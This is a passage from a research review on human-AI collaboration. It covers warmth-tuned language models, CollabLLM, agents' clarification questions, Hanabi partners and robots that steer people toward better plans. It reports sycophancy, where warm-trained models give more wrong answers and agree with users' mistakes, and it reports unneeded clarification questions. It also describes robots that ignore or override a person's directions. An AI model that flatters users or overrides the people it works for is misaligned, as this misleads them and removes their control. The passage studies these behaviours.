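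Each model answered questions with known answers before and after this training: 500 each on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and medicine (MedQA), and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the model and the test. After training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, but it reached 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which must refer to the worst conditions, not to ordinary questions.

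Several checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible for the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on a test of broad knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but controlling for length only reduced the average increase in errors to 7.0 points. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, depending on the model and the condition. When the researchers instructed three models to be warm instead of training them, accuracy sometimes fell too, but by less and not as consistently.

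The study did not include models trained on ChatGPT's original replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, either in the original wording or in the warm style. The table shows the three models' average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

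| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| TriviaQA | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| MedQA | 5.0 | 5.3 |

The losses are nearly the same, so for these models the damage seems to come from the training conversations rather than the tone. This casts doubt on the earlier result for Llama-8b, the one model that both studies used. It casts less doubt on the results for Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, the three models that Ibrahim and colleagues also trained on cold replies, with little or no harm. The new study also used almost ten times as many conversations, and it tested TruthfulQA and MedQA with multiple-choice questions, whereas the earlier one let the models answer freely. Small models may lose accuracy after any training on this material, and larger ones only when the replies are warm.

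Shi and colleagues also trained models to vary their tone with the subject. In one set of examples, replies were direct for mathematics, firm where the model needed to resist agreeing with the user, professional for medicine and warm only for emotional support. On a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure, all three models did better when trained on these examples than on uniformly warm ones. The same was true when they varied the tone of the ChatGPT conversations. The test has only 125 questions, but the same result in all six comparisons suggests that warmth reduces an assistant's honesty less when the assistant is warm only where the situation calls for it.

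In a separate test where users stated their views, the small models still gave a non-sycophantic answer less than 10 per cent of the time, whatever their training. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports an experiment in which 13 models played characters who were more or less agreeable. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic, though one of the others showed a moderate relationship in the opposite direction.

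These three studies measured the models' answers but not how much people liked the models, although Ibrahim and colleagues did confirm that people perceived the trained models as warmer. The results therefore cannot show how much accuracy a company would give up for a given gain in approval.

Tone and agreement can also affect users separately. In one of their experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied both, so some people read a friendly reply that disagreed with them and others read a machine-like reply that agreed. Agreement made people feel more in the right, but a warm tone had no significant effect on this or on their willingness to make amends. Making an assistant sound colder would therefore do little good if it still agreed with users.

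Making an assistant disagree more often has its own risk. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy can leave a model less able to change its answer when it should, such as when a user points out a real mistake.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Supporters of human-centred agents can accept this view and reply that adapting to people is different from pleasing them. The target-catching agents of Mayer and colleagues and the Honor of Kings agent of Gao and colleagues received no reward for ratings. People also often rejected Bottom-Feeder's deference when there were plenty of targets.

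An assistant that adapts may even have to do something less pleasing at first, such as asking a question instead of answering one. Ordinary training on human feedback discourages this because people judge each reply by itself. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation:

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^{*}(\text{conversation so far} + m_j + \text{future turns} \mid g)\right]$$

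Here m_j is the model's reply at turn j and g is the user's goal. To estimate the average, another language model plays the user and continues the conversation several times. The reward R* for a whole conversation has three parts:

$$R^{*} \approx S(\text{final answer}, \text{reference}) - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{length}, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}$$

The first part scores the final result against a known solution. The second penalises long conversations, with λ setting the size of the penalty. The third is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. This rating is itself a form of approval, but a model that relied on it alone would lose points for poor or long-winded work.

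In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, without giving details. One reply provides code straight away, but the code also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user does not want. The other reply asks what the user needs. A judge of helpfulness prefers the first reply because it looks more complete. A reward based only on the immediate result gives neither reply any credit, since the code is wrong and the question contains no code. A reward based on the whole conversation is higher for the question, because the user's answer leads to correct code.

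Wu and colleagues used this reward to train several versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. With simulated users, one version solved 16.5 per cent of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 11 per cent for the original model and 12.5 per cent for the original when told to ask more questions. On programming tasks, the figures were 13, 9.3 and 11 per cent. The gains are clear, though the trained model still failed most of the time.

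The researchers also had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. They report 17.6 per cent higher satisfaction with CollabLLM. People spent 10.4 per cent less time with it than with the original model, and 15.6 per cent less than with the original model instructed to ask questions. They gave the documents written with CollabLLM an average score of 8.5 out of 10, and 57 per cent rated their document very good, compared with 39 per cent of those who used the original model.

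The study measured the time saved, but participants rated the quality of their own documents, and someone who has enjoyed a conversation may think better of the document it produced. Ratings from independent readers would have been a better test. The study does show that people can prefer an assistant that questions them. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

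The same training sometimes made the model ask for clarification when it didn't need to. In a reading test, it asked about 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent for the original model. But it also asked about 28 per cent of clear questions, up from about 10 per cent.

### How often an agent should ask before it acts

The question matters more for agents that write whole programs, send messages or make purchases, since a wrong guess can cost more than an unhelpful reply. Asking makes sense when

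$$q \, L > c$$

where q is the probability that the answer prevents a mistake, L is the cost of that mistake and c is the cost to the user of being interrupted. If a question takes two minutes to answer and a mistake takes thirty minutes to undo, the agent should ask whenever q is above one in fifteen. Before it deletes files that nobody can recover, it should ask even when it is almost sure.

Current agents often ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits, some of whom left out part of what they wanted. Most of these omissions occurred in tasks that involved finding information, where only GPT-6 Astra (23 per cent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8 per cent) asked a question in more than 5 per cent of cases. Of the 609 questions that all the agents asked, 24 per cent were about something the user had left out,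 53 per cent were about something the user had already said, and the rest were about neither. If only 24 per cent of questions can prevent a mistake, the mistake has to be more than four times as bad as the interruption for an average question to be worthwhile.

On tasks that involved taking an action, the agents mostly followed the user's wishes. They asked in 78 per cent of cases when the user wanted to review things first and in 16 per cent when the user had told them to go ahead. But they still did not ask in about one in five of the cases where the user wanted a review.

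It is unclear whether asking the user questions improved the results. *PersonaCUABench* compared attempts at the same task and found that four models scored higher when they asked a question, while five scored lower. Part of the problem was that 9 per cent of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task. Attempts with such an answer scored 0.14 on average, and the others scored 0.29.

Asking better questions seems to help more than asking more questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask software users only about things that affect the task and that they are likely to know. The model solved 36.8 per cent of tasks with incomplete instructions, about the same as GPT-5, but asked an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Beyond a certain point, further questions often brought no improvement or made the results worse. *CONTRA* (2026) similarly asks a question only if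 different answers would lead to programs that behave differently. The paper leaves the effect on developers' effort to future work.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) gives coding agents, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, 100 jobs for a client simulated by a language model. It separately scores how well the agents establish the client's requirements and whether the finished software passes every test. Like the other tests of question-asking described here, it measures outcomes rather than satisfaction, and a simulated client doesn't get tired of questions.

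*Designing AI agents that know when to step back* describes a prototype agent that explains more and seeks approval more often when the work is risky or the user is a beginner. Some early users welcomed the guidance. Another wanted to see the agent's plan beforehand but found the highest setting "too annoying because I had to approve everything". These are only comments, with no results on how well people completed their tasks, but they suggest that people differ too much in how much interruptions bother them for one fixed rate of asking to suit everyone.

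Two other papers explain why evidence on both satisfaction and success is scarce. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points to a severe shortage of public records of conversations between people and coding assistants. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collects such sessions from real users, argues that strong results on selected problems with careful instructions do not carry over to everyday use.

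*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) comes closer, because it tested people as well as the code and asked them about working with the agents. It found that coding agents made people more productive but harmed their understanding of the code. After finishing a program, participants had to extend it, which only 16 per cent had expected. A user who rates an agent when the program first runs has no reason to count the lost understanding. That loss may not matter to someone who never opens the code again, but someone who has to maintain it may come to regret working with an agent they liked.

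## Do people prefer the partner that scores best?

In Overcooked, people have usually preferred the agent with the highest team score. In Mayer and colleagues' target-catching game and in Honor of Kings, they preferred agents whose teams did no better and sometimes slightly worse. The card game Hanabi helps explain the difference, because a partner there can score well and still be very hard to understand.

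### Two Hanabi partners with similar scores

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared SmartBot, which follows rules written by a programmer, with Other-Play, which learned the game by reinforcement learning. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it more, because its designers had trained it to play with unfamiliar partners.

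To prevent the private codes that self-play agents develop, Other-Play trains two copies of the agent together but randomly renames the colours for one of them:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\right]$$

Here φ is a random renaming of Hanabi's five colours, φ(π) is the same policy playing with the new names, and J is the expected score. Red keeps its name in only one renaming out of five, so a signal that relies on red usually fails, and the agent has to find signals that work whatever the colours are called. In a test described in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), people averaged 15.75 points with such an agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent that scored about 24 with copies of itself.

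Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each agent, without telling them which was which. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another $50. Participants rated the team and the agent after every game and compared the two agents at the end.

Participants' scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it more reliable and easier to understand, and thought it was the better player. Neither agent had a clear advantage on mental workload. Playing with Other-Play sometimes took little effort because people had given up trying to work with it. After several wasted hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

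Three participants gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed, even though they had scored far better with Other-Play. Each had reached 24 of the 25 possible points in a game with Other-Play. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Across all participants, ratings of how well the team was playing rose only slightly with the score (r = 0.28), and ratings of how well the agent was playing had no significant link to the score.

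The 19 people who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, but the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Experienced players also tended to score higher with SmartBot, but not clearly with Other-Play. They know what a hint usually means among people, but this knowledge was apparently of little use with Other-Play. Renaming the colours does not remove every private code. Some Other-Play agents use a colour hint to signal that they will discard their fifth card, which a person could work out only by watching many games.

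The study found no significant difference between the two agents' scores, but with 29 people it could have missed a real one. It also included only one agent of each kind, so it could not show whether people disliked learned agents in general or only Other-Play.

### A wider choice of Hanabi partners

Siu and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with 241 participants and eight agents, including SmartBot and a bot that made random legal moves. The score that people achieved with an agent correlated only weakly with their teamwork rating (r = 0.35), accounting for about 12 per cent of the variation in ratings. Among the seven agents other than the random bot, the correlation was only 0.20 and the share 4 per cent, so much of the overall link came from people giving the random bot low ratings.

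Luck explains part of this. Some deck orders make a high score impossible however well the pair plays, and a person can reasonably like their partner after such a game.

The score also depends on how researchers count lost games. Hanabi ends early when the team makes its third mistake. This happened in 57 per cent of the 2,040 games that people played with AI partners in *The Convention Gap* (2026). The games averaged 7.2 points under strict scoring, which penalises such a loss, and 12.1 under partial scoring, which gives credit for the cards already played. Teams of a person and an AI scored 3.5 points less than pairs of AI agents under strict scoring, but about the same under partial scoring. Someone who has just lost a game because of a misleading hint will probably hold it against the partner, even if the team keeps most of its points.

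In the 2025 study by Siu and colleagues, ratings were sharply lower when the agent more often discarded cards it should have known were playable. The person sees a useful card wasted, perhaps after giving a hint about it. In the researchers' model, the teamwork rating drops by about nine points for each additional percentage point of moves that are discards of this kind.

That figure is an extrapolation, because no agent made the mistake in more than 0.5 per cent of its moves. A player makes roughly 30 moves in a two-player game, so even the agent that made the mistake most often would throw away such a card only about once in every six or seven games. Many participants may never have seen it. The agents that made this mistake probably also did other things that people disliked.

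Three of the eight agents came from off-belief learning, which deals with private codes in another way. A Hanabi player has to infer their own cards from their partner's moves, and a code develops when two copies of an agent learn to read the same hidden meaning into a move. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), the agent instead interprets past moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them:

$$P(\text{own cards} \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\text{own cards}) \; P(\text{history} \mid \text{own cards}, \pi_0)$$

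At the first level, π₀ makes random moves. If the partner hints that a card is a 3, the agent learns only that it is a 3, since a random player has no reason to choose one hint over another. The agent then learns the best way to play with this literal reading. At the next level, a new agent interprets past moves as if a first-level agent had made them, so it can infer that its partner probably pointed out the 3 because the card was useful.

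Each level has a single best policy given the beliefs from the level below, so agents that train separately end up playing alike instead of inventing different codes. In three-player Hanabi, separately trained agents at the fourth level averaged 23.0 points together, compared with 17.4 for Other-Play agents.

People rated the off-belief agents among the highest of the eight and scored more with them than people do with Other-Play. This showed that people don't reject agents simply because they are learned. People probably liked the off-belief agents because their moves mean roughly what a person would expect. The agents also score very well with their own copies, but that is unlikely to be the reason, since Other-Play does too. They are still less flexible than human partners, who can introduce new conventions during a game and adjust to each other's.

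A learned agent again came last in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth et al., 2026), in which 94 students played Hanabi with three partners. On a six-point scale of how cooperative the partner seemed, the students gave another person 4.1, a rule-based agent modelled on human play 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4. But the learned agent had trained only with that rule-based agent, and agents trained with a single partner tend to make more mistakes with anyone else. The students rated their own contribution about equally with all three partners, so they do not seem to have blamed themselves. Attig and colleagues leave the link between these ratings and task performance to later research, so the low rating could reflect poor results as much as play that was hard to understand.

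### Warmth, competence and personal gain

People quickly judge strangers on warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can act on their intentions). McKee and colleagues tested whether the same judgements predict which agents people prefer. Their three experiments, with a total of 501 participants, used Coins, a game in which one player can gain at the other's expense.

Each player has a colour, and coins in both colours appear in a small room. A player earns one point for any coin they pick up, but if the coin is their partner's colour, the partner loses two points. Taking a partner's coin therefore raises the taker's score but lowers the pair's combined score by one point.

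The researchers trained each agent on a mixture of its own points and its partner's:

$$U = r_{\text{own}} \cos\theta + r_{\text{partner}} \sin\theta$$

With θ = 0°, the agent is selfish and every coin is worth 1 to it. With θ = 45°, the agent is prosocial. A coin in its own colour is worth about 0.7 to it and a coin in its partner's colour about −0.7, so it learns to leave its partner's coins alone. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its moves with random ones, a setting they called "trembling hand". As intended, participants found the prosocial agents warmer and the agents without the random moves more competent.

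In the first two experiments, 200 people played 12 one-minute games each and compared two agents after every second game. In the third, 301 people could choose to play again with the same agent or alone. Every outcome earned two extra points in the second and third experiments, so nobody could lose points.

People preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. The table shows how each measure changed the odds of preferring an agent or, in the third experiment, of playing with it again. Each figure is an odds ratio for a rise of one standard deviation in that measure, with the other two held constant. A ratio above 1 means the odds go up.

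| Measure | First experiment | Second experiment | Playing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived warmth | 3.02 | 5.56 | 2.27 |
| Person's own score | 2.13 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Perceived competence | 0.85 | 0.80 | No significant effect |

Warmth was the best predictor each time, including when people's answers determined how they played the next round. In a model of the third experiment that left out the score, each additional point of warmth on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of playing again by 2.1. An increase of that size would raise a 50 per cent chance of playing again to 68 per cent.

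In the first two experiments, competence counted against an agent, which McKee and colleagues had not expected. The rules of the game may explain this, because a skilled selfish agent takes more of the person's coins than a clumsy one. People did prefer the clumsy version of the selfish agent. A clumsy partner is also easier to take coins from. One participant admitted taking coins from an agent "because it was easy", and felt bad about it.

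People also earned more points with the prosocial agents, which makes it hard to tell whether they valued the agents' good intentions or the points. About 18 coins appear in a one-minute game. If a selfish agent takes four of the person's coins, the person loses 8 points in penalties alone. Participants in the first experiment averaged only about 6 points a game and were paid ten cents a point.

Warmth did predict preferences among people with the same score, which suggests that points were not the only reason. But participants never saw a running total, only the three most recent coins either player had taken. Their warmth ratings may have been partly an estimate of how often the agent had taken their coins. The researchers could have tested this by giving people back the points they lost whenever an agent took their coins. If people had still preferred the prosocial agents, the lost points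 could not have been the reason.

The person's score by itself accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in preferences in the first experiment, but only 21 per cent in the second. For the second experiment, McKee and colleagues had added two points to every outcome, because people tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. This gave the person two extra points whenever either player picked up any coin, so their score depended more on how many coins the players collected and less on how the agent treated them.

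In the third experiment, someone quick enough to reach most of the coins could have earned more by playing alone than by staying with a prosocial agent. A person got three points for each coin they collected themselves, but two for each coin the agent collected in its own colour.

The warm agents may well have been the best for the team too, so these results do not show that people gave up a better team result for a warmer partner. The analysis used each person's own score, and McKee and colleagues did not test whether the pair's total predicted preferences. When the agents trained with copies of themselves, pairs of prosocial agents earned much more together than pairs of selfish ones, whose combined total stayed around zero.

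### Competence when everyone has the same goal

A competent partner is less threatening when it cannot gain at the person's expense. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026) showed 90 people simulated swarms of ten small robots searching for a hidden target area, a task that was complete once every robot had reached it. They made 125 versions of the swarm by varying the robots' speed, the distance they kept from each other, and how long a robot signalled to its neighbours about the target before going there. Each person rated 15 swarms for warmth, competence and how much they would want the swarm as a team.

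Perceived competence predicted preference more strongly than warmth did, and both predicted it more strongly than actual performance, measured by how quickly the swarm finished. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived competence went with a 0.92-point rise in preference, compared with 0.74 for warmth and 0.12 for performance.

The low figure for performance is for swarms that people found equally warm and equally competent. If finishing quickly makes a swarm look competent, the model counts that part of the benefit under competence. Suppose a one-standard-deviation improvement in performance raised perceived competence by 0.3 standard deviations. It would then add 0.28 points of preference through competence and 0.12 directly, for a total of 0.40.

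Still, the robots' speed had no significant effect on perceived competence, even though it affected how soon the swarm finished. Increasing the distance between robots from 4 to 36 centimetres raised the competence rating by about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. Warmth ratings depended on how long the robots shared the target's location. Sharing it for 16 seconds added about 0.7 points compared with not sharing it, and several observers described the sharing as helping the other robots.

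The observers only watched, so they lost nothing if a swarm was slow or unhelpful. In a second study, 16 people each steered one of the robots and earned 50 pence for every successful round. Miyauchi and colleagues asked them about joint effort instead of preference, so their results don't show whether competence would still outweigh warmth for people who take part.

Observers had found some swarms both warm and competent. Participants in this second study rated those swarms lower than the observers had, and rated the swarms at the other extreme higher. The researchers attribute the difference to taking part rather than observing. But chance could produce the same pattern. The researchers chose swarms for the second study using the observers' ratings, and only about ten observers had rated each swarm, so some of the chosen swarms had probably received unusually high or low ratings by luck.

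Competence also seems to matter more than warmth in Hanabi, where both players share one score. Attig and colleagues found that how cooperative a partner seemed correlated more strongly with perceived competence than with perceived warmth for all three partners. The correlations were 0.76 with competence and 0.59 with warmth for the rule-based agent, 0.67 and 0.43 for the learned agent, and 0.84 and 0.55 for the human partner. People filled in these scales in the same session, which tends to inflate correlations, but not obviously more for competence than for warmth.

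Experiments modelled on factory work gave similar results. Gombolay and colleagues reported in 2015 that a robot allocated tasks within a human-robot team more efficiently than a person did, and that people preferred to leave the allocation to the robot. The workers gave up part of the planning but still had a share of the assembly to do. This may be why the robot's efficiency did not bother them, while people in the target-catching game were bothered by the highest-scoring agent, which took the targets they were pursuing.

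### When the score carries more weight

People's preference for the higher-scoring agent depends on how much higher its score is. Yang and colleagues had 66 people play a cooperative game with three agents. An agent that predicts its partner's intentions averaged 476 points, while the other two averaged 370 and 356. Forty-eight participants ranked the best-scoring agent first, 8 chose the agent that averaged 370, and 10 chose the one that averaged 356. So people clearly favoured an agent that scored almost 30 per cent more than the next best, but the 14-point gap between the other two made no visible difference to first-place rankings.

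The agent that predicts intentions may also have been easier to work with, so people may have been responding to that rather than to its score. Comparing two agents with almost equal scores does not settle the question either, because people then have little reason to choose by score. The 2021 Hanabi study shows that other qualities can decide people's preference when scores are similar, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do if one partner reliably scored ten points higher.

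People also need to see that a partner is helping. In Overcooked, a good partner brings an onion or moves out of the way, and the benefit is obvious within seconds. In Hanabi, a clever move can look like a mistake to someone who doesn't know the reason for it. A wasted hint is plainly the partner's fault, whereas the final score depends on both players and the deck.

A clear win or loss may have a stronger effect on ratings. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people who won a game with an AI teammate gave it an average trust score of 3.36, compared with 2.44 among those who lost or drew. They also rated the team as more cohesive (2.82 compared with 1.94). The study covered only 21 games, and the teammate may have played better in the 13 that people won.

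People can rate an agent favourably even when it leads. After people played with the steering agent, Sheng and Paleja asked them about fluency, trust, satisfaction and the balance of work. They generally rated it well compared with the other trained agents, so they did not seem to resent being steered. However, the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate loss of goodwill.

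Asking people to name their favourite partner can also hide how much they value points. Participants in the 2021 Hanabi study could name SmartBot without having to play another game with it. One of the three participants who reached 24 points averaged about 23 with Other-Play and 12 with SmartBot. At the dollar a point that Siu and colleagues paid in 2025, this participant would have earned about $11 less per game with SmartBot than with Other-Play, but neither Hanabi study had people choose a partner for further paid games.

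## When does adapting to a person lower the team's result?

People who choose a considerate partner do not always score fewer points. In the example with two targets, giving way lowered the team's score only when the agent had time for both and the person might miss theirs. In Honor of Kings, teams won slightly less often when the agents helped a player with personal goals. Whether adapting lowers the team's result seems to depend mainly on whether the task needs both partners, how good the person's own strategy is, and whether the person would switch to a better one.

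### Tasks that one partner could do alone

Biswas and colleagues compared two Overcooked kitchens. In Forced Coordination, one cook has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots, so they must pass items across a counter. In Counter Circuit, either cook can make soup alone.

To count constructive interdependencies, they describe each action a by the facts it requires, pre(a), and the facts it makes true, add(a). One player's action and a later action by the other are interdependent if the first supplies what the second requires:

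$$\mathrm{add}(a_j) \subseteq \mathrm{pre}(a_i), \qquad i \neq j$$

When one cook puts an onion on the counter, the condition "onion on counter" becomes true, and the other cook can pick up an onion there only if that condition is true. Biswas and colleagues call this pair of actions constructive only if the onion ends up in a soup that counts towards the goal and the cooks do not just pass it back and forth. The cook who gave the onion away must not get it back in the same state, and the cook who took it must not have held it in that state before.

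Thirty-six students, including five in a pilot study, played with four kinds of agent, all trained to maximise the score. The table shows averages for each kind. An unanswered offer is an action by the person that could have enabled an action by the agent, but that the agent did not follow up.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: reward | Constructive interdependencies | Offers unanswered | Forced Coordination: reward | Constructive interdependencies | Offers unanswered |
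|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Forced Coordination, teams that cooperated more also earned more (r = 0.81). In Counter Circuit, the correlation was only 0.19. The rules of the game explain much of the first result. A soup needs three onions and a dish, all of which have to cross the counter in Forced Coordination, and each delivery normally earns 20 points. This works out to one hand-over for every 5 points, almost exactly the ratio in the table. An agent there cannot score without working with its partner, so cooperating does not conflict with scoring. In Counter Circuit, a good score is very weak evidence that the agent responded to the person.

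The share of unanswered offers is probably too high, because people sometimes put an onion down just to free their hands. But the agents did no better with a program that deliberately left onions on the counter for them. In Counter Circuit, HSP and Fictitious Co-Play took none of these onions, and their teams scored no points. COLE ignored 89 per cent of the program's offers and scored 36 points, while MEP ignored 76 per cent and scored 43. So a benefit to the team does not explain why the agents ignored their partner.

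Biswas and colleagues trace the habit to training. Passing an onion helps only if the partner picks it up, which rarely happens while both players are still learning. Suppose a pair delivers 3 soups a game when each cook works alone and 5 when they pass onions, but none if one passes and the other doesn't respond. Passing is then better only if the partner responds more than 60 per cent of the time. An agent that seldom meets such a partner learns to carry its own onions and may never find out that passing is faster. But adapting by passing onions would be a mistake with a partner who responds less than 60 per cent of the time, because the pair would average fewer soups than if each cook worked alone.

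### A reward for working together

As a remedy, Biswas and colleagues added constructive interdependencies to the training reward:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + 0.3 \, r_{\text{teaming}}$$

Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and HSP agents trained for 5 million steps each, with and without the second term. Cooperation rose steadily during training with the term but hardly changed without it. The task reward was about the same in both versions.

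The small weight may explain why the task reward did not fall. If each constructive interdependence counts as one, a soup made entirely from passed items has four, which add 1.2 points to the 20 for delivering it, so an agent has little reason to give up a soup for a few more hand-overs.

These experiments were preliminary, and the comparison covers only training. No people played with the new agents, so it is unknown whether the agents would accept more of people's offers or whether people would like them better. Someone who had left onions on the counter all game might be pleased to see the agent use them, but an agent that keeps handing onions to a person who prefers to work alone could be a nuisance.

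Some evidence from people suggests that adapting helps when a task needs both partners. In the game Team Space Fortress, one player acts as bait so that a fortress opens its shield to fire, and the other shoots it through the gap. In *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, Li, Ni and colleagues first studied pairs of people and found that those who changed their play for a new partner tended to do better. They then built an agent with a library of 11 ways to play the shooter and 13 ways to play the bait. The agent identifies which style the person's play most resembles and adopts the style that works best with it. Teams with this agent scored 42.3 per cent more than teams with an agent that switched styles at random, but this comparison is weak because random switching would disrupt most teams. The reported advantage over an agent that did not adapt is that the team reached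 a stable level of play sooner.

### When the person has picked the worse plan

The Team Space Fortress agent takes the person's style as given and looks for the best response to it. If the style is poor, even the best response may give a poor result, and the team would do better if the person changed their style.

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, tested this with a simulated robot that helps a person carry a table out of a room. The robot does better facing the door, because its sensor can then see the way out. The researchers started the table turned slightly the other way to make the worse plan look quicker, and kept only participants who preferred that plan. At each step, the person and the robot each chose which way to turn the table, and it moved only if they chose the same way.

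The study compared three robots. The first always followed the better plan. The second learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them, a method called cross-training, and then acted on what it had learned. The third estimated how willing the person was to change plans. It assumed that someone who sees the robot following a different plan switches to it with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. It started by following the better plan and updated its estimate of α from the person's reaction.

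As a simplified example, suppose the robot considers α values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 equally likely, so its average estimate is 0.5. If the person sticks to their plan once, Bayes' rule lowers the average to 0.25. If they do so again, it falls to about 0.17. The robot gives way when the estimate is so low that insisting on its own plan is no longer worth the delay.

With the guiding robot, 57 per cent of people used the better plan, compared with 26 per cent after cross-training (p = 0.036). Everyone with the insistent robot used the better plan because they could not finish otherwise. But people rated the insistent robot less trustworthy than the guiding one (p = 0.048), and a fifth of them made negative comments about its behaviour. Their satisfaction did not differ significantly. People also rated the guiding robot's trustworthiness, its actions and the collaboration no worse than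 they did after cross-training, though the researchers had agreed to count a shortfall of up to half a point on a five-point scale as no worse.

The 69 participants watched online videos of the table turning, so none of them had to hold up a heavy table while a robot stayed still. Doing so might have annoyed them more.

Adapting can also fail when both partners do it at once. In a pilot study with 30 people, an earlier version of the guiding robot considered only the person's latest step. In 23 per cent of cases, the two kept swapping plans, like pedestrians who step aside in the same direction, and some participants were strongly dissatisfied. Having the robot consider the last three steps solved the problem.

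### When only the robot can act

A robot that cannot move a table alone has to give way to a stubborn partner, even if it is designed only to maximise task performance. It does not have to give way if the person only gives directions. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) had 51 people use a joystick to direct a real robot arm towards one of two bottles. The joystick input was only a suggestion, so a robot built to maximise the task reward would always have ignored it.

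The researchers therefore penalised the robot for disagreeing with the person. It earned 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for reaching the other, but lost 0.32 points for each step on which it appeared to be pursuing a different bottle from the person. About three such steps cancelled out the extra point for reaching the better bottle.

Participants first named the bottle they wanted, and the researchers then made the other one the better choice. One robot always went for the better bottle, one always helped the person reach their preferred bottle, and one tried to guide willing participants to the better one. Each person worked with a single robot for three trials. The robot that always went for the better bottle had the best results by design. The guiding robot came second, with 9 of 16 people choosing the better bottle in the last trial. Of the 17 people whose robot always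 helped with their preferred bottle, 15 went for the worse bottle every time. Both differences in performance were significant.

People trusted the guiding robot more than the insistent one (p = 0.010) and rated it higher for collaboration (p = 0.017). It did not differ significantly from the robot that followed them on either measure. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same pattern in table-carrying, walking past a robot in a corridor, and the joystick task. Teams performed better with the guiding robot than with one that only follows, and trust was similar.

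Another possible reason for the low trust in the insistent robot is that people thought the joystick was broken. The researchers warned the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but the paper mentions no such warning for the insistent robot's group.

The better bottle was better only according to the robot's reward function. People saw no sign that it was lighter or easier to grasp, and they lost nothing by choosing the other. Guiding someone is probably easier when they can see what is wrong with their plan. In the table experiment, some people tried to explain the robot's behaviour by guessing that it could not move backwards. The robot might have persuaded more people by telling them it needed to see the door, but neither experiment tested this.

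### People who learn to hold out

A robot that gives way to its partner can lower the team's result when the same pair does the job again. Nikolaidis and colleagues had 43 people carry the table in two rounds and erased the robot's estimate of the person between rounds. In the first round, 47 per cent adopted the better plan, and they all kept to it in the second. Only 13 per cent of those who had refused changed their minds, although the refusers now trusted the robot more than at the start. They had also become more confident in their own ability, understandably, because their plan had worked.

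In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Among those who had refused to adapt with the table, 79 per cent refused again in the hallway, while half of those who had adapted with the table adapted again. Several people explained that they had seen the robot give in before and expected it to do the same in the hallway. One wrote, "so I stood my ground". The link between the two tasks was weak, but the explanations suggest that a robot that gives way may teach people to wait for it to do so.

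This changes the calculation for a robot that will work with one person for a long time. Suppose the better plan saves g seconds each time, the pair will do the job n more times, an argument now costs c seconds, and the person will switch permanently with probability α. Insisting for a while saves time on average if

$$\alpha \, n \, g > c$$

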